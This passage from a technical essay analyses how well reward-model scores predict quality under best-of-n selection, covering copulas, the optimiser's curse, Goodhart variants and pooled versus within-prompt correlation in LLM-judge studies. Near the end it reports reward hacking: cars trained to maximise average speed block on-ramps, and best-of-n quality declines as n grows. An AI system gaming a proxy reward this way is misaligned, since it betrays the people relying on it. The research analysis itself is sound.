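Upper-tail dependence measures one such difference. Among the outputs in the top share t by score, some fraction are also in the top share t by quality. The coefficient of upper-tail dependence, λ, is the limit of this fraction as t goes to zero. Malevergne and Sornette report in *Investigating Extreme Dependences* that λ is zero for the normal copula at any correlation below 1. But the fraction falls slowly as t shrinks. With ρ = 0.71, it is about 48% for the top tenth and 27% for the top hundredth.

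The Clayton copula, turned around so that its strong dependence lies at the top, does have upper-tail dependence. It has a parameter θ, and the probability that an output is in the top share t on both measures is

(2t^(−θ) − 1)^(−1/θ)

Dividing by t and letting t go to zero gives λ = 2^(−1/θ), or 0.71 for θ = 2. About 71% of the outputs in a very small top share by score are then also in the same top share by quality, however small that share is. Hofert (2020), in *Right-truncated Archimedean and related copulas*, proves that truncating a Clayton distribution leaves its copula unchanged, even if only one variable is truncated. For the reversed version, every rank measure therefore has the same value in the top 1% of scores as in the full sample.

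Hofert also covers the Frank copula, which has no upper-tail dependence and loses its association much faster than the normal copula. The Frank copula's parameter shrinks in proportion to the fraction of outputs kept, so keeping 1% leaves almost no association. In the next table, all three copulas have the same accuracy on random pairs.

| Copula | λ | Random pairs | Pairs in the top 1% of scores | Pairs of best-of-100 winners |
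|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed Clayton, θ = 2 | 0.71 | 75% | 75% | 81% |
| Normal, ρ = 0.71 | 0 | 75% | 59% | 63% |
| Frank, θ = 5.7 | 0 | 75% | 50% | 51% |

In each row, the reward model ranks winners more accurately than it ranks the top 1%, because winners' scores vary more widely. With the reversed Clayton copula, accuracy is even higher among winners than among random outputs. A team that knows only that its reward model orders 75% of random pairs correctly can't tell whether its accuracy on pairs of winners is near 50% or above 80%.

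Selection can still improve quality when λ is zero. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) calls cases like the normal model "benign Goodhart's law", where the correlation among top-scoring outputs goes to zero while their expected quality grows without limit.

λ also does not determine the Pearson correlation among the highest-scoring outputs. Malevergne and Sornette give an example that applies when quality is a multiple of the score plus independent noise, and both the score and the noise have long tails, with the noise having the longer one. In that case λ is zero, but the Pearson correlation among outputs that score above a cut-off approaches 1 as the cut-off rises, because the spread of their scores grows with it.

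Malevergne and Sornette warn that λ is very hard to estimate, because few observations lie above a high cut-off. Distinguishing the three copulas in the table is easier. Of 3,000 randomly drawn outputs with accurate quality labels, 30 are in the top 1% by score. On average, about 21 of those 30 would also be in the top 1% by quality under the reversed Clayton copula, 8 under the normal copula and 2 under Frank's.

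## Which decisions each correlation informs

In the normal model, a reward model whose correlation with quality is ρ = 0.7 among random outputs has a correlation of only 0.39 among best-of-100 winners. Whether this drop makes the reward model less reliable under optimisation depends on what "reliable" means.

### Three senses of "reliable"

The word can refer to the correlation, to the size of the reward model's errors, or to the gain in quality from selecting by its scores. For ρ = 0.7, the normal model gives these values:

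| Measure | Random outputs | Best-of-100 winners |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of score with quality | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| Typical error when predicting quality from the score (residual spread) | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Expected difference in quality per unit of score (slope) | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The correlation between score and quality is different for random draws than for best-of-a-hundred outputs, but someone who predicts an output's quality from its score will typically be wrong by 0.71 in both cases.

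A thermometer that is typically wrong by one degree behaves the same way. Its readings correlate almost perfectly with the temperature over a whole year, but may correlate poorly over a mild week in July. The thermometer is no less accurate that week, so people can still use it to tell the temperature to within about a degree.

### What selection gains

The winner's expected quality is ρm, where m is the expected value of the largest of n standard normal draws. A perfect selector would choose on quality itself. Since quality is also standard normal, its expected gain is m. Recovery is the share of that gain that the proxy achieves:

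ρm / m = ρ

This holds at every n. With ρ = 0.7, for example, best-of-100 gains 1.76 out of a possible 2.51.

For choosing among fresh random samples, the right correlation is the one measured on random samples within a prompt. It doesn't overstate how useful the reward model is for this task, because the model chooses among ordinary outputs, even though users see only the winners. The same correlation can help decide whether to improve the reward model or draw more samples. At n = 100, raising ρ from 0.7 to 0.8 improves the average winner about as much as nearly tripling the number of samples.

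Psychologists knew this result long before language models. Brogden (1949), in *A New Coefficient*, called recovery "selective efficiency" and showed how to compute it directly. In a worked example, a yes-or-no predictor picks 12 of 51 cases. Those 12 have an average criterion score of 4.91, compared with 4.00 for all 51. The 12 best cases would have averaged 6.02, so the predictor achieves a gain of 0.91 out of a possible 2.02, or 45%.

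Brogden found that the share of the possible gain that selection recovers equals the correlation at every cut-off if quality rises linearly with the score and the two distributions have the same shape. These conditions are also sufficient for best-of-n. If the shapes differ, the share can be well below the correlation. For example, if scores are spread evenly between two limits, the relationship is still linear and ρ is still 0.7, best-of-100 gains 1.19, only about 50% of the possible 2.4 or so. The share is also hard to interpret unless quality is measured in meaningful units.

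Exponential tilting, an alternative to best-of-n, gives nearly the same gain without lowering the correlation. It multiplies each output's probability by exp(tS) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) analyse this method in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*. It achieves the highest average proxy reward for a given KL divergence from the base model. When scores are standard normal, tilting moves the score distribution up by t without narrowing it, so the correlation stays at 0.70. The KL divergence is then t²/2. At 3.6 nats, the KL divergence for best-of-100, t is 2.69 and average quality is 1.88, slightly above the 1.76 from best-of-100.

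The derivation by Choi and colleagues explains why the gains are so similar. The extra quality from a little more pressure depends on the covariance of score and quality divided by the variance of the score. That ratio is the slope of the line, which is 0.7 under both procedures.

### Decisions for which the random-sample correlation is too high

Some decisions depend on how well the score orders winners. A company might send the lowest-scoring winners to human reviewers, or keep only the highest-scoring ones as training data. For ρ = 0.7, the score orders 63% of pairs of winners correctly, compared with 75% of pairs of random outputs. Keeping the top tenth of random outputs by score raises their average quality by 1.23, while keeping the top tenth of best-of-100 winners raises theirs by only about 0.6.

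Comparing two optimised models is harder still. Each prompt pits two high-scoring outputs against each other, much like two best-of-n winners. Averaging over many prompts cancels independent errors, but not an error that one model's outputs share. For instance, if one model tends to write in a style that the reward model overrates, the residual e no longer averages zero for that model.

Suppose two such models have average scores of 2.4 and 2.6. The straight line predicts that the second is better by 0.14, but if its average residual is 0.2 lower, it is actually worse by 0.06. With 1,000 prompts, the gap in average score would be about ten standard errors, so collecting more scores would not correct the ranking. A correlation computed on random outputs from the base model cannot reveal this problem, because the residual averages zero over those outputs by construction.

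In a third case, a team trains a new model on the winners and then runs best-of-n again with the same reward model. With n = 100 in both rounds, the first round gains 1.76. If training reproduces the winners' average and spread, and the new model's scores are roughly normal, those scores have a standard deviation of 0.43. The best of 100 new draws then exceeds the new average by 2.51 × 0.43 = 1.08. Multiplying by the slope of 0.7 gives a second gain of about 0.75. A third round would add only 0.32.

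The new model's outputs vary in quality with a standard deviation of 0.77, and a perfect selector could gain about 1.94 in the second round. The reward model recovers 0.39 of that gain, which matches its correlation with quality among the winners. Using the original correlation of 0.7 would predict a gain of 1.36, almost twice the true figure. The new model's outputs are now the random sample, so ρ needs to be estimated from them.

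The normal approximation somewhat underestimates the second gain, because winners' scores have a longer upper tail than a normal curve. If the new model reproduced the winners' score distribution exactly, the best of 100 new draws would be equivalent to the best of 10,000 original draws, and the second gain would be 0.94. A model fine-tuned on a limited number of winners may not reproduce the rarest ones that accurately.

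Using a different reward model in the second round would help more. If its correlation with quality were also 0.7 on the original outputs, and its errors were independent of the first model's, the second round would gain about 1.2. This is an upper estimate, because reward models that share training data or a base model probably share some errors.

Animal breeders face the same problem every generation, because they choose parents by estimated breeding value and later choose again among the offspring. According to *Response to genomic selection*, choosing the parents usually removes 70% to 90% of the variance in the measure used for selection, however accurate that measure is. Best-of-100 removes 82%. *Emerging issues in genomic selection* puts the resulting reduction in breeders' response to selection at 22% to 27%, whereas in the calculation above the second round of best-of-100 gains 57%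 less than the first. Breeders lose less because offspring differ from their siblings, which restores some of the variance. The calculation for language models includes no source of new variation, and a training method that provided one would make the second round more productive.

*Reliability of pedigree-based and genomic evaluations in selected populations* reports breeding simulations in which reliability figures from the unselected population considerably overestimated the reliability of selection after about 20 generations, mainly because earlier selection had removed variance. When parents were chosen at random instead, the figures were accurate after an adjustment for inbreeding.

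### The optimiser's curse

A winner's score can also be misleading as a forecast of quality. For ρ = 0.7 and n = 100, the average winner's proxy reward is 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, but its true quality is only 1.76 standard deviations above. Smith and Winkler (2006) call this kind of disappointment the optimizer's curse. Even if every estimate is right on average, the highest of several tends to be too high, because overestimated options are more likely to rank first.

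Smith and Winkler's simplest example has three options. If all three have the same true value and each estimate has a standard error of 1, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. The table shows how this overestimate changes as the true values move apart. Its figures come from Smith and Winkler (2007), *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, because a simulation error made most of the original disappointment figures too small.

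| Gap between true values | Average disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The chosen option falls furthest short of its estimate when all the options are equally good, even though no choice could then be a mistake. Gelman (2026) explains in *The optimizer's curse* that the problem is an overly optimistic naive estimate of the result, not bad decisions by the optimiser.

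An average winning score that hardly changes between runs is poor evidence that quality is as high as the score suggests, because picking the largest of many estimates can give a result that is stable but far too high. *The Random Analyst* (Biau, 2026) gives an example with 2,981 independent estimates of a quantity whose true value is 0, each with a standard error of 0.10. The largest estimate averages 0.354, with a standard deviation of only 0.033 across repetitions, so it is more stable than any single estimate chosen in advance but much less accurate.

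A team can avoid the curse by checking the result on data that played no part in the choice. Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, tested this on 262 past experiments at the online retailer Zalando. The study used a quick proxy metric to decide on changes, then measured their effect on a slower metric that the company cares about. With one standard method for choosing the proxy, the measured reward was 0.562 when both metrics came from the same customers, but 0.249 when they came from different customers. Chance differences among customers had affected both metrics in the first case, making the decisions look better than they were. The equivalent mistake in best-of-n is to judge winners by the scores that selected them.

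### Regressional Goodhart and shrinkage

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call the underlying mechanism regressional Goodhart. In their simple model, the proxy is the goal plus normally distributed noise, so selecting for a high proxy selects for both. With ρ = 0.7, the noise has about the same variance as quality. Measured in standard deviations of quality, the best of 100 samples scores an average of 3.58, of which 1.76 is quality and 1.82 is noise.

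The correction is to shrink the score towards the mean. Multiplying a standardised score by ρ gives 0.7 × 2.51 = 1.76, which closes the gap. For a score in the units of quality, Gao and colleagues give the factor as the variance of quality divided by the combined variance of quality and noise. This equals ρ², or 0.49 here, and 0.49 × 3.58 is again 1.76. Neither factor depends on n, so an output with a given score has the same predicted quality whether it beat 99 others or was the only draw.

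Manheim and Garrabrant write that regressional Goodhart "cannot be avoided", while *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as apparently the easiest form to beat ("just use Bayes!"). Both are right, because Bayes' rule, which produces the shrinkage factor, removes the error in the forecast but does not close the gap between 1.76 and the 2.51 that a perfect selector would gain. Only a better proxy can close that gap. Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017) advises choosing the option with the highest proxy value even so, because under this mechanism alone it still has the highest expected quality.

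That advice assumes that every score is equally reliable. If a reward model is much noisier on some kinds of output than on others, each kind needs its own shrinkage factor, and shrinking can change which output wins. For example, an output with a standardised score of 2.5 and a factor of 0.4 has an expected quality of 1.0, which is worse than the 1.4 expected of an output with a score of 2.0 and a factor of 0.7. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) uses a model of this kind to shrink each experiment's estimated effect by its own factor.

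The shortfall in quality and the fall in correlation can each occur without the other. Multiplying every winner's score by 0.7 removes the shortfall but leaves the winners' correlation at 0.39, because rescaling doesn't change a correlation. Under the exponential tilt, the correlation stays at 0.70, but the average quality of 1.88 still falls short of the average score of 2.69.

Retraining the reward model between rounds may not remove the shortfall either. Gao and colleagues analysed reinforcement learning that periodically collects fresh human feedback, under the simplifying assumption that each new reward model is as good as the last. Their formula has one term for the initial rate of gain and another for the decline under heavy optimisation. More rounds reduce the decline but do not change the initial rate, which includes the loss from regressional Goodhart.

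### Berkson's paradox

Restriction of range is easy to confuse with Berkson's paradox, in which selection creates a correlation between two unrelated variables. The usual example is a college that admits people who are either academically strong or good at sport. The two abilities can be negatively correlated among its students even if they are independent in the population, because a student who is weak in one must be strong in the other to get in. The paradox arises only when selection depends on both variables.

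In the normal model, best-of-n selection shrinks the correlation between score and quality towards zero but never changes its sign. Berkson's paradox doesn't explain this fall, because best-of-n selects on the score alone. The paradox does apply to the two parts of the score, quality and noise. They are uncorrelated among random outputs but have a correlation of −0.69 among best-of-100 winners, where they offset each other as the two averaged reward model scores did.

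People helping to choose the outputs can also change the correlation between score and quality. If the original correlation is 0.7, keeping the top 1% of outputs by the sum of standardised proxy reward and standardised true quality changes it to −0.29. Keeping the top 1% by proxy reward alone changes it to +0.29. A team that studies only published answers, which needed both a high reward-model score and an editor's approval, could therefore find that higher scores go with lower quality, even though the score predicts quality well across all the answers the language model produced.

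### If the slope is not constant

However, real proxies may not have a constant slope. The gain formula uses the slope at the scores where winners lie, whereas the random-sample correlation comes mostly from outputs with ordinary scores. Suppose expected quality rises by 0.75 per unit of score up to a score of 1.5, then stops rising. Only 7% of random outputs score above 1.5, and the random-sample correlation is again 0.7, but best-of-100 winners would have an average quality of 1.15 instead of 1.76.

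Choi and colleagues try to detect such bending before optimisation begins. Their forecast of the gain at a KL divergence of d is

A√d + Bd

In the normal model, A is √2·ρ and B is zero. A negative B means the gains start to level off. Two proxies with the same correlation can have different values of B. On several collections of human-rated text, forecasts that included B were more accurate than forecasts from A alone, but the test covered only gentle optimisation, with d up to 0.10, and even best-of-2 has a KL divergence of 0.19.

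There is also a theoretical reason why recovery cannot stay constant indefinitely as n grows. In the model of Aouad and colleagues, true quality is normally distributed and the proxy comes from a limited number of human comparisons. This puts a ceiling on the gain from selecting with the proxy, and the ceiling rises only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Past a certain point, a larger n increases the gain from perfect selection but not the gain from using the proxy.

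Further optimisation is useless if the slope falls to zero and harmful if it becomes negative. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that which of these happens depends on the tail of the proxy's errors. Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall as proxy reward kept rising, which cannot happen under their simple model of regressional Goodhart.

The correlation among winners is a poor test of whether the slope changes, because it is low even when the slope is constant. With ρ = 0.7 and a constant slope, best-of-100 winners should average about 1.76 standard deviations above mean quality, so a much lower average would be a clearer warning.

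## Correlation across prompts and within a prompt

The prediction that recovery equals ρ applies to outputs for a single prompt, but developers often calculate the correlation by pooling outputs from many prompts, some easier than others. A reward model that gives higher scores on the easy prompts will have a good pooled correlation with quality, even if its scores don't identify the best of four answers to the same prompt.

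This invented example is an extreme case:

| Prompt | Scores of its four answers | Quality of the same answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.35, 0.20, 0.35, 0.30 |
| Medium | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 0.60, 0.45, 0.60, 0.55 |
| Easy | 9, 10, 11, 12 | 0.85, 0.70, 0.85, 0.80 |

The Pearson correlation between reward and quality is 0.91 over all twelve answers but exactly zero within each prompt. Best-of-4 returns the last answer in each row, whose quality is the average for that prompt, so recovery is 0%. The reward model correctly orders all 48 pairs of answers to different prompts, but best-of-n only compares answers to the same prompt.

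### Splitting the correlation

Each score is the sum of the average score for its prompt and a deviation from that average, and the same is true of quality. Best-of-n compares outputs that share a prompt average, so only the deviations affect which output wins. Let b_S and b_R be the shares of the variance in score and in quality that lie between prompts. Then

pooled correlation = √(b_S · b_R) · r_between + √((1 − b_S)(1 − b_R)) · r_within

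where r_between is the correlation between the prompt averages and r_within the correlation between the deviations. In the example, b_S is 0.90, b_R is 0.92, r_between is 1 and r_within is 0, which gives 0.91.

Social scientists call a correlation between group averages an ecological correlation. They call the mistake of applying it to individuals the ecological fallacy. *What can ecological studies tell us about death?* credits Robinson (1950) with the first mathematical account of how an ecological correlation can differ from the correlation across individuals.

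Machine translation provides a real case close to the invented example. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (Dilanni and Deutsch, 2025) compared 26 automatic metrics with human ratings of English-to-German translations. One metric was a control that receives only the source text, so it gives every translation of a passage the same score and is useless for choosing between them. Its pooled correlation was still 0.26, which ranked it 13th, ahead of the well-known metrics BERTScore (0.20) and BLEU (0.15).

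Dilanni and Deutsch also prove that a pooled Pearson correlation equals the correlation between differences in score and differences in quality over all pairs of outputs, including pairs from different prompts. With four answers to each of 5,000 prompts, only about one pair in 6,700 comes from the same prompt.

There are two common ways to calculate a within-prompt correlation. *Ties Matter* (2023) gives the formula for one, which averages the correlations from each prompt. A prompt with four nearly identical answers then counts as much as one whose answers differ greatly. Dilanni and Deutsch instead pool the differences between answers to the same prompt. If every prompt has the same number of answers, the result equals r_within in the formula above. Pooling suits best-of-n better because recovery also depends most on the prompts whose answers differ most.

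Pooling can also make a reward model look worse than it is. If arbitrary shifts in the zero point between prompts cause half the variance in scores, and average quality is the same for every prompt, a within-prompt correlation of 0.7 becomes a pooled correlation of 0.49.

### Four answers to each of 5,000 prompts

Landesberg measured both correlations on prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from language models. Each prompt had four candidate answers: two from Llama-3.3-70B, one from the same model with a different system prompt, and one from the larger Llama-405B. GPT-5 graded every answer, and Landesberg compared the grades with reference labels between 0 and 1.

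| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Pooled correlation | 0.47 |
| Within-prompt correlation | 0.27 |
| Recovery | 21.0% |
| Top-1 accuracy | 31.6% |
| Pairs with tied scores | 67% |

Top-1 accuracy is the share of prompts where selection returned the best-labeled answer. Guessing would give 25% if every prompt had a single best answer, so the judge did only slightly better than chance. A close second scores the same as the worst answer on this measure, so recovery is the better guide to what users gain.

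Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. With these shares, the formula implies that the prompt averages had a correlation of about 0.53 and contributed 0.41 of the pooled correlation of 0.47. Differences between answers to the same prompt contributed the other 0.06. A perfect within-prompt correlation would have raised the pooled correlation only to 0.63, if the variance shares and prompt averages had stayed the same.

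The labels are a weak point of the study. They appear to come from the benchmark in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), where GPT-5 supplied them instead of human raters. If so, the same version of GPT-5 served as the judge and produced the labels, and the correlations measure how well two sets of its grades agree.

Best-of-n also normally draws all its candidates from one model, whereas these came from several model configurations. Landesberg tested the usual arrangement on just 24 prompts, drawing four answers per prompt from Llama-3.3-70B, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and GPT-5.2 supplying the labels. The pooled correlation was 0.70 and the within-prompt correlation was 0.29, but recovery was only 2.2%. The recovery figure is very uncertain because there were so few prompts.

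Five other judges, each tested on about 500 of the Chatbot Arena prompts, also had higher pooled than within-prompt correlations:

| Judge | Pooled correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

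The within-prompt correlation predicted recovery to within six percentage points for every judge. The pooled correlation was too high by 11 to 23 points.

The gap between the pooled and within-prompt correlations should shrink when quality varies less between prompts, and it did on a set of 512 mathematics problems with 32 answers each. Only 30% of the variance in correctness was between problems. The pooled correlation was 0.38, the within-prompt correlation was 0.30, and recovery was 30%.

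Pooled correlation and recovery also depend on which candidates are compared. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each Chatbot Arena prompt, the correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at choosing among the original four answers. A team should therefore measure recovery on candidates like those its system will generate.

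### How this differs from restriction of range

Moving from a pooled to a within-prompt correlation resembles restriction of range, because removing the variance between prompts leaves scores that vary less. The restriction formula even appears to work. Within-prompt differences make up 26% of the variance in the judge's scores, and with v = 0.26 the formula reduces the pooled correlation of 0.47 to 0.26, close to the within-prompt correlation of 0.27 that Landesberg found.

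But this match is a coincidence. Both correlations use all 20,000 answers, with no selection on the proxy. Removing the prompt averages reduces variance in quality as well as in score, and it can change the slope. The restriction formula assumes that the slope and the residual spread stay the same. In this study both fell by about half, and the two changes nearly cancelled out.

*Bias magnification in ecologic studies* shows that a pooled slope is a weighted average of the slope within groups and the slope between group averages. Landesberg's figures imply that, when both score and label are scaled from 0 to 1, a 0.10 difference in score corresponds to a difference of about 0.08 in the label in the pooled data, but only 0.04 within a prompt. A team that used the pooled slope to forecast the gain from best-of-n would expect about twice the true gain.

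Best-of-n also restricts the range of reward scores within each prompt. In the normal model, best-of-4 would lower a within-prompt correlation from 0.27 to 0.19 among the selected responses.

### Ties and coarse scores

The normal model predicts a recovery of 27% for a within-prompt correlation of 0.27, somewhat above the 21.0% that Landesberg measured. Ties are one likely reason, because at least two answers shared the top score on 99% of prompts and the system chose among them at random.

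Having only about 20 distinct scores should do little harm by itself. In Landesberg's calculations for a judge with a fixed amount of noise, rounding continuous scores to 20 levels lowered recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%. Rounding to five levels lowered it to 40.8%.

A bigger problem is that a judge may give most answers the same few scores. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) examined a small public sample of the benchmark by Landesberg and Narayan, scored by GPT-4.1-nano. Of the scores, 61% were exactly 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. The judge gave tied scores to 12 of 14 pairs of answers from a model and its clone, but only 2 of 20 pairs in which one answer was deliberately unhelpful. These counts are small, but they suggest that ties are most common between similar answers, which are the ones best-of-n usually has to choose between.

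Asking a judge to compare two answers directly removes most ties. Landesberg tested this with GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs, treating each pair as a best-of-2 choice. Compared with separate scores, direct comparison cut the tie rate from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. In the 3,662 pairs where the separate scores tied but the labels differed, direct comparison gave a preference 97.9% of the time, and 78.5% of those preferences were correct.

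The 61.2% is probably too high for ordinary candidates. One answer was deliberately bad in 500 of the pairs, and such easy choices raise recovery under either method.

The results for choosing among four answers are mixed. On 100 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini's recovery was 26.2% when it scored answers separately and 12.3% when it compared all six pairs, which took more than twice as many tokens. GPT-5 also did worse with comparisons on 40 prompts, with a recovery of 68.6% against 79.8% for separate scores. On a set of 3,741 prompts, comparisons raised recovery from 20.7% to 51.3%, but hardly any of those prompts had all six comparisons. A gain on pairs may therefore not carry over to larger groups.

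Two other remedies helped less. Landesberg averaged five scores for each answer on 500 prompts, which reduced ties for first place from 99% of prompts to 29% but raised accuracy only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Recalibrating the scores with an increasing function raised the pooled correlation by about 23% on average across the five other judges, but left recovery almost unchanged because it preserves the order of the scores within each prompt.

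### When differences between prompts help

Developers also use reward models to choose training data from many prompts at once, for instance by keeping the highest-scoring 30% of all answers. Adding a constant to every score on one prompt doesn't change which answer best-of-n picks, but it can change which answers are in that top 30%.

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested whether score differences between prompts are useful when selecting answers from many prompts at once. The study used 378 prompts with four answers each, which human raters had graded for helpfulness from 0 to 4. For each of six reward models, the researchers kept the 454 highest-scoring answers out of all 1,512. They then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score an average for its prompt, estimated from 12 other answers. The subtraction did not change the order of answers within any prompt,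 so best-of-4 would have returned the same answers.

It nevertheless lowered the average helpfulness of the selected answers for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Selecting by the original scores had given an average helpfulness of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for random selection and 3.73 for selection by the ratings. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the model with the largest loss, the share of the possible gain over random selection fell from 49% to 13%. Half of its selected answers changed. The answers it no longer selected had an average rating of 3.31, and their replacements averaged 2.65.

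The subtraction did harm because the answers to some prompts really were better than the answers to others. About 26% of the variance in the human ratings was between prompts, and the reward models' scores reflected part of it. In a test of instruction following, the subtraction again hurt all six models. In a test on news summaries, it lowered the estimated quality for five models and barely changed it for the sixth.

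A reward model can also become better within prompts and worse across them. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise identical reward models with and without a loss term that pulls the average score for each prompt towards that prompt's average rating. At the larger of two model sizes, the version without this term ordered more within-prompt pairs correctly (76.1% against 75.3%), but the answers it selected across prompts were 0.12 points less helpful.

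Selecting answers with higher ratings may not produce better training data. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fine-tuned language models on answers selected with and without the subtraction, they found no difference between the results. Selecting by the original scores also favours prompts that already have good answers, so a developer who wants to train on hard prompts might prefer to select within each prompt.

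Score differences between prompts also do not always reflect differences in quality. On HelpSteer2, another set of rated answers, average human ratings hardly varied between prompts, yet differences between prompts made up 34% to 64% of the variance in the six models' scores. A correlation pooled across prompts on those data would understate how well the models choose among answers to the same prompt.

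### Matching the correlation to the decision

| Decision | Correlation to measure |
|---|---|
| Return the best of n answers to one prompt | Within-prompt |
| Keep the top 30% of answers across many prompts | Pooled |
| Accept every answer above a fixed score | Pooled |

Comparing two models on the same prompts needs a different check, because the judge may overrate one model's style. Landesberg and Narayan recommend collecting some quality labels for each model and testing whether the calibrated scores are too high or too low on average. For a deliberately unhelpful model, the scores were 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1.

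A company that sends its lowest-scoring winners to human reviewers first chooses a winner for each prompt, then chooses which winners to review. The first choice depends on the within-prompt correlation, and the second depends on the pooled correlation among the winners. A judge like the one in Landesberg's main study would probably be better at finding the questions that received poor answers than at choosing the best answer to each question.

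## When the proxy's errors change in the upper tail

Restriction of range alone never makes a larger n harmful. In the normal model, the winners' expected quality, ρm, rises with every extra draw. A larger n can lower expected quality only if the relation between score and quality changes near the top of the score range. Manheim and Garrabrant call this extremal Goodhart, where a proxy that works in ordinary cases fails in the extreme cases that optimisation selects.

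Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give an example from a traffic simulator. When people drive normally, a higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. But when self-driving cars were trained to maximise average speed, they learned to block the highway's on-ramps. This kept traffic on the highway moving freely but left the cars on the ramps stuck there indefinitely.

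### What a correlation guarantees

Suppose a team knows ρ and nothing else about how quality depends on score. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this is enough for a lower limit on the true gain, as long as selection is mild. They measure the strength of selection by the χ² (chi-squared) divergence. Let w be an output's probability under best-of-n divided by its probability under the base model. The χ² divergence is the average of (w − 1)² over random outputs. At quantile u the ratio w is n·u^(n−1), and Mroueh works out the integral:

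χ² = n²/(2n − 1) − 1 = (n − 1)²/(2n − 1)

To derive the limit, put S and R in standard units and let D = S − ρR. Over random outputs, D has mean 0 and variance 1 − ρ². Weighting random outputs by w turns them into winners, so the average of D among winners is the average of wD among random outputs. Since D averages zero there, this is also the average of (w − 1)D. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it cannot exceed the square root of the average of (w − 1)² times the average of D²:

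average of D among winners ≤ √((1 − ρ²)χ²)

The left-hand side is the proxy gain minus ρ times the true gain. Rearranging gives

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²)χ²))

For normal scores the proxy gain is m. With ρ = 0.7, the values are:

| n | Proxy gain (m) | √χ² | Guaranteed true gain | True gain if the slope is constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 0.31 | 0.72 |
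| 8 | 1.42 | 1.81 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| 11 | 1.59 | 2.18 | 0.04 | 1.11 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.69 | none (−0.23) | 1.24 |

The guarantee is largest at n = 4 and disappears by n = 12. It disappears because √χ² grows roughly as √(n/2), while m grows only as √(2 log n). For a judge with a correlation of 0.5, the guarantee holds only up to n = 5. Even with a correlation of 0.9, it holds only until n is nearly 60.

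A negative limit doesn't mean that selection does harm. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which both proxy and true reward could improve, yet the limit never rises above zero. But a correlation of ρ = 0.7 can't by itself guarantee that selection helps when n is 12 or more. For every such n, one can construct a proxy with normal scores and that correlation whose winners are worse on average than random outputs. The construction starts from the straight line and adds the most damaging curve that leaves the correlation at 0.7.

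In this worst case for best-of-16, quality rises with the score until the score is about 0.9 standard deviations above its mean, then falls steeply, so the top 5% of outputs by score are worse than average. More than half of winners come from that top 5%, and the average winner is 0.22 standard deviations worse than a random pick. For the team with best-of-64, the average winner in the worst case is about 2 standard deviations below mean quality, whereas the normal model predicts 1.64 above it. Real reward models are unlikely to behave this badly, but a team would need evidence other than ρ to confirm that.

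### The calibration curve

In the worst case, true quality falls at high proxy scores. The calibration curve, Q(u), shows that a larger n can do harm only when this happens. Q(u) is the average true quality of outputs at quantile u of the proxy reward within a prompt.

The winner's quantile has density n·u^(n−1). Once that quantile is known, the other n − 1 draws carry no further information about the winner's quality, because the draws are independent. The winner's expected quality at that quantile is therefore just Q(u), and averaging over quantiles gives

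V(n) = ∫ Q(u) · n·u^(n−1) du, for u from 0 to 1

where V(n) is the average quality of winners. A reward model affects best-of-n only through Q. The residual spread doesn't appear in the formula, and neither does the scale of the scores.

The effect of one extra draw follows from the same idea. The new output changes the result only if it outscores the current winner, and it then moves the selection up the curve from the old quantile to the new one. It crosses a given level u if all n earlier draws are below u and the new one is above it, which happens with probability uⁿ(1 − u). So

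V(n + 1) − V(n) = ∫ uⁿ(1 − u) dQ(u)

Here dQ(u) is the change in Q over a tiny step at u. The weights uⁿ(1 − u) are never negative, so the average quality of winners can fall only if Q falls somewhere. The weight is largest at u = n/(n + 1), which for n = 64 is the 98.5th percentile. A dip in Q far below that percentile barely affects whether a 65th draw helps.

In an invented example, quality equals the score's quantile, u, for the lowest 95% of scores, then falls linearly to zero at the highest score. The correlation between quantile and quality is 0.90.

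| n | 1 | 2 | 6 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality of winners | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.28 |

Best-of-6 gives the highest quality here. By n = 32 the team would do better to return a random output.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, had already set up the problem in quantiles. They list four patterns as n grows: steady improvement, steady decline, a rise followed by a fall, and a fall followed by a rise. They call the rise and fall "reward hacking" and the fall and rise "reward grokking". Their theorem states that no other pattern can occur for any bounded measure of quality, but this is too strong. If Q(u) = u − u^10 + u^100, the integral gives

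V(n) = n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 10) + n/(n + 100)

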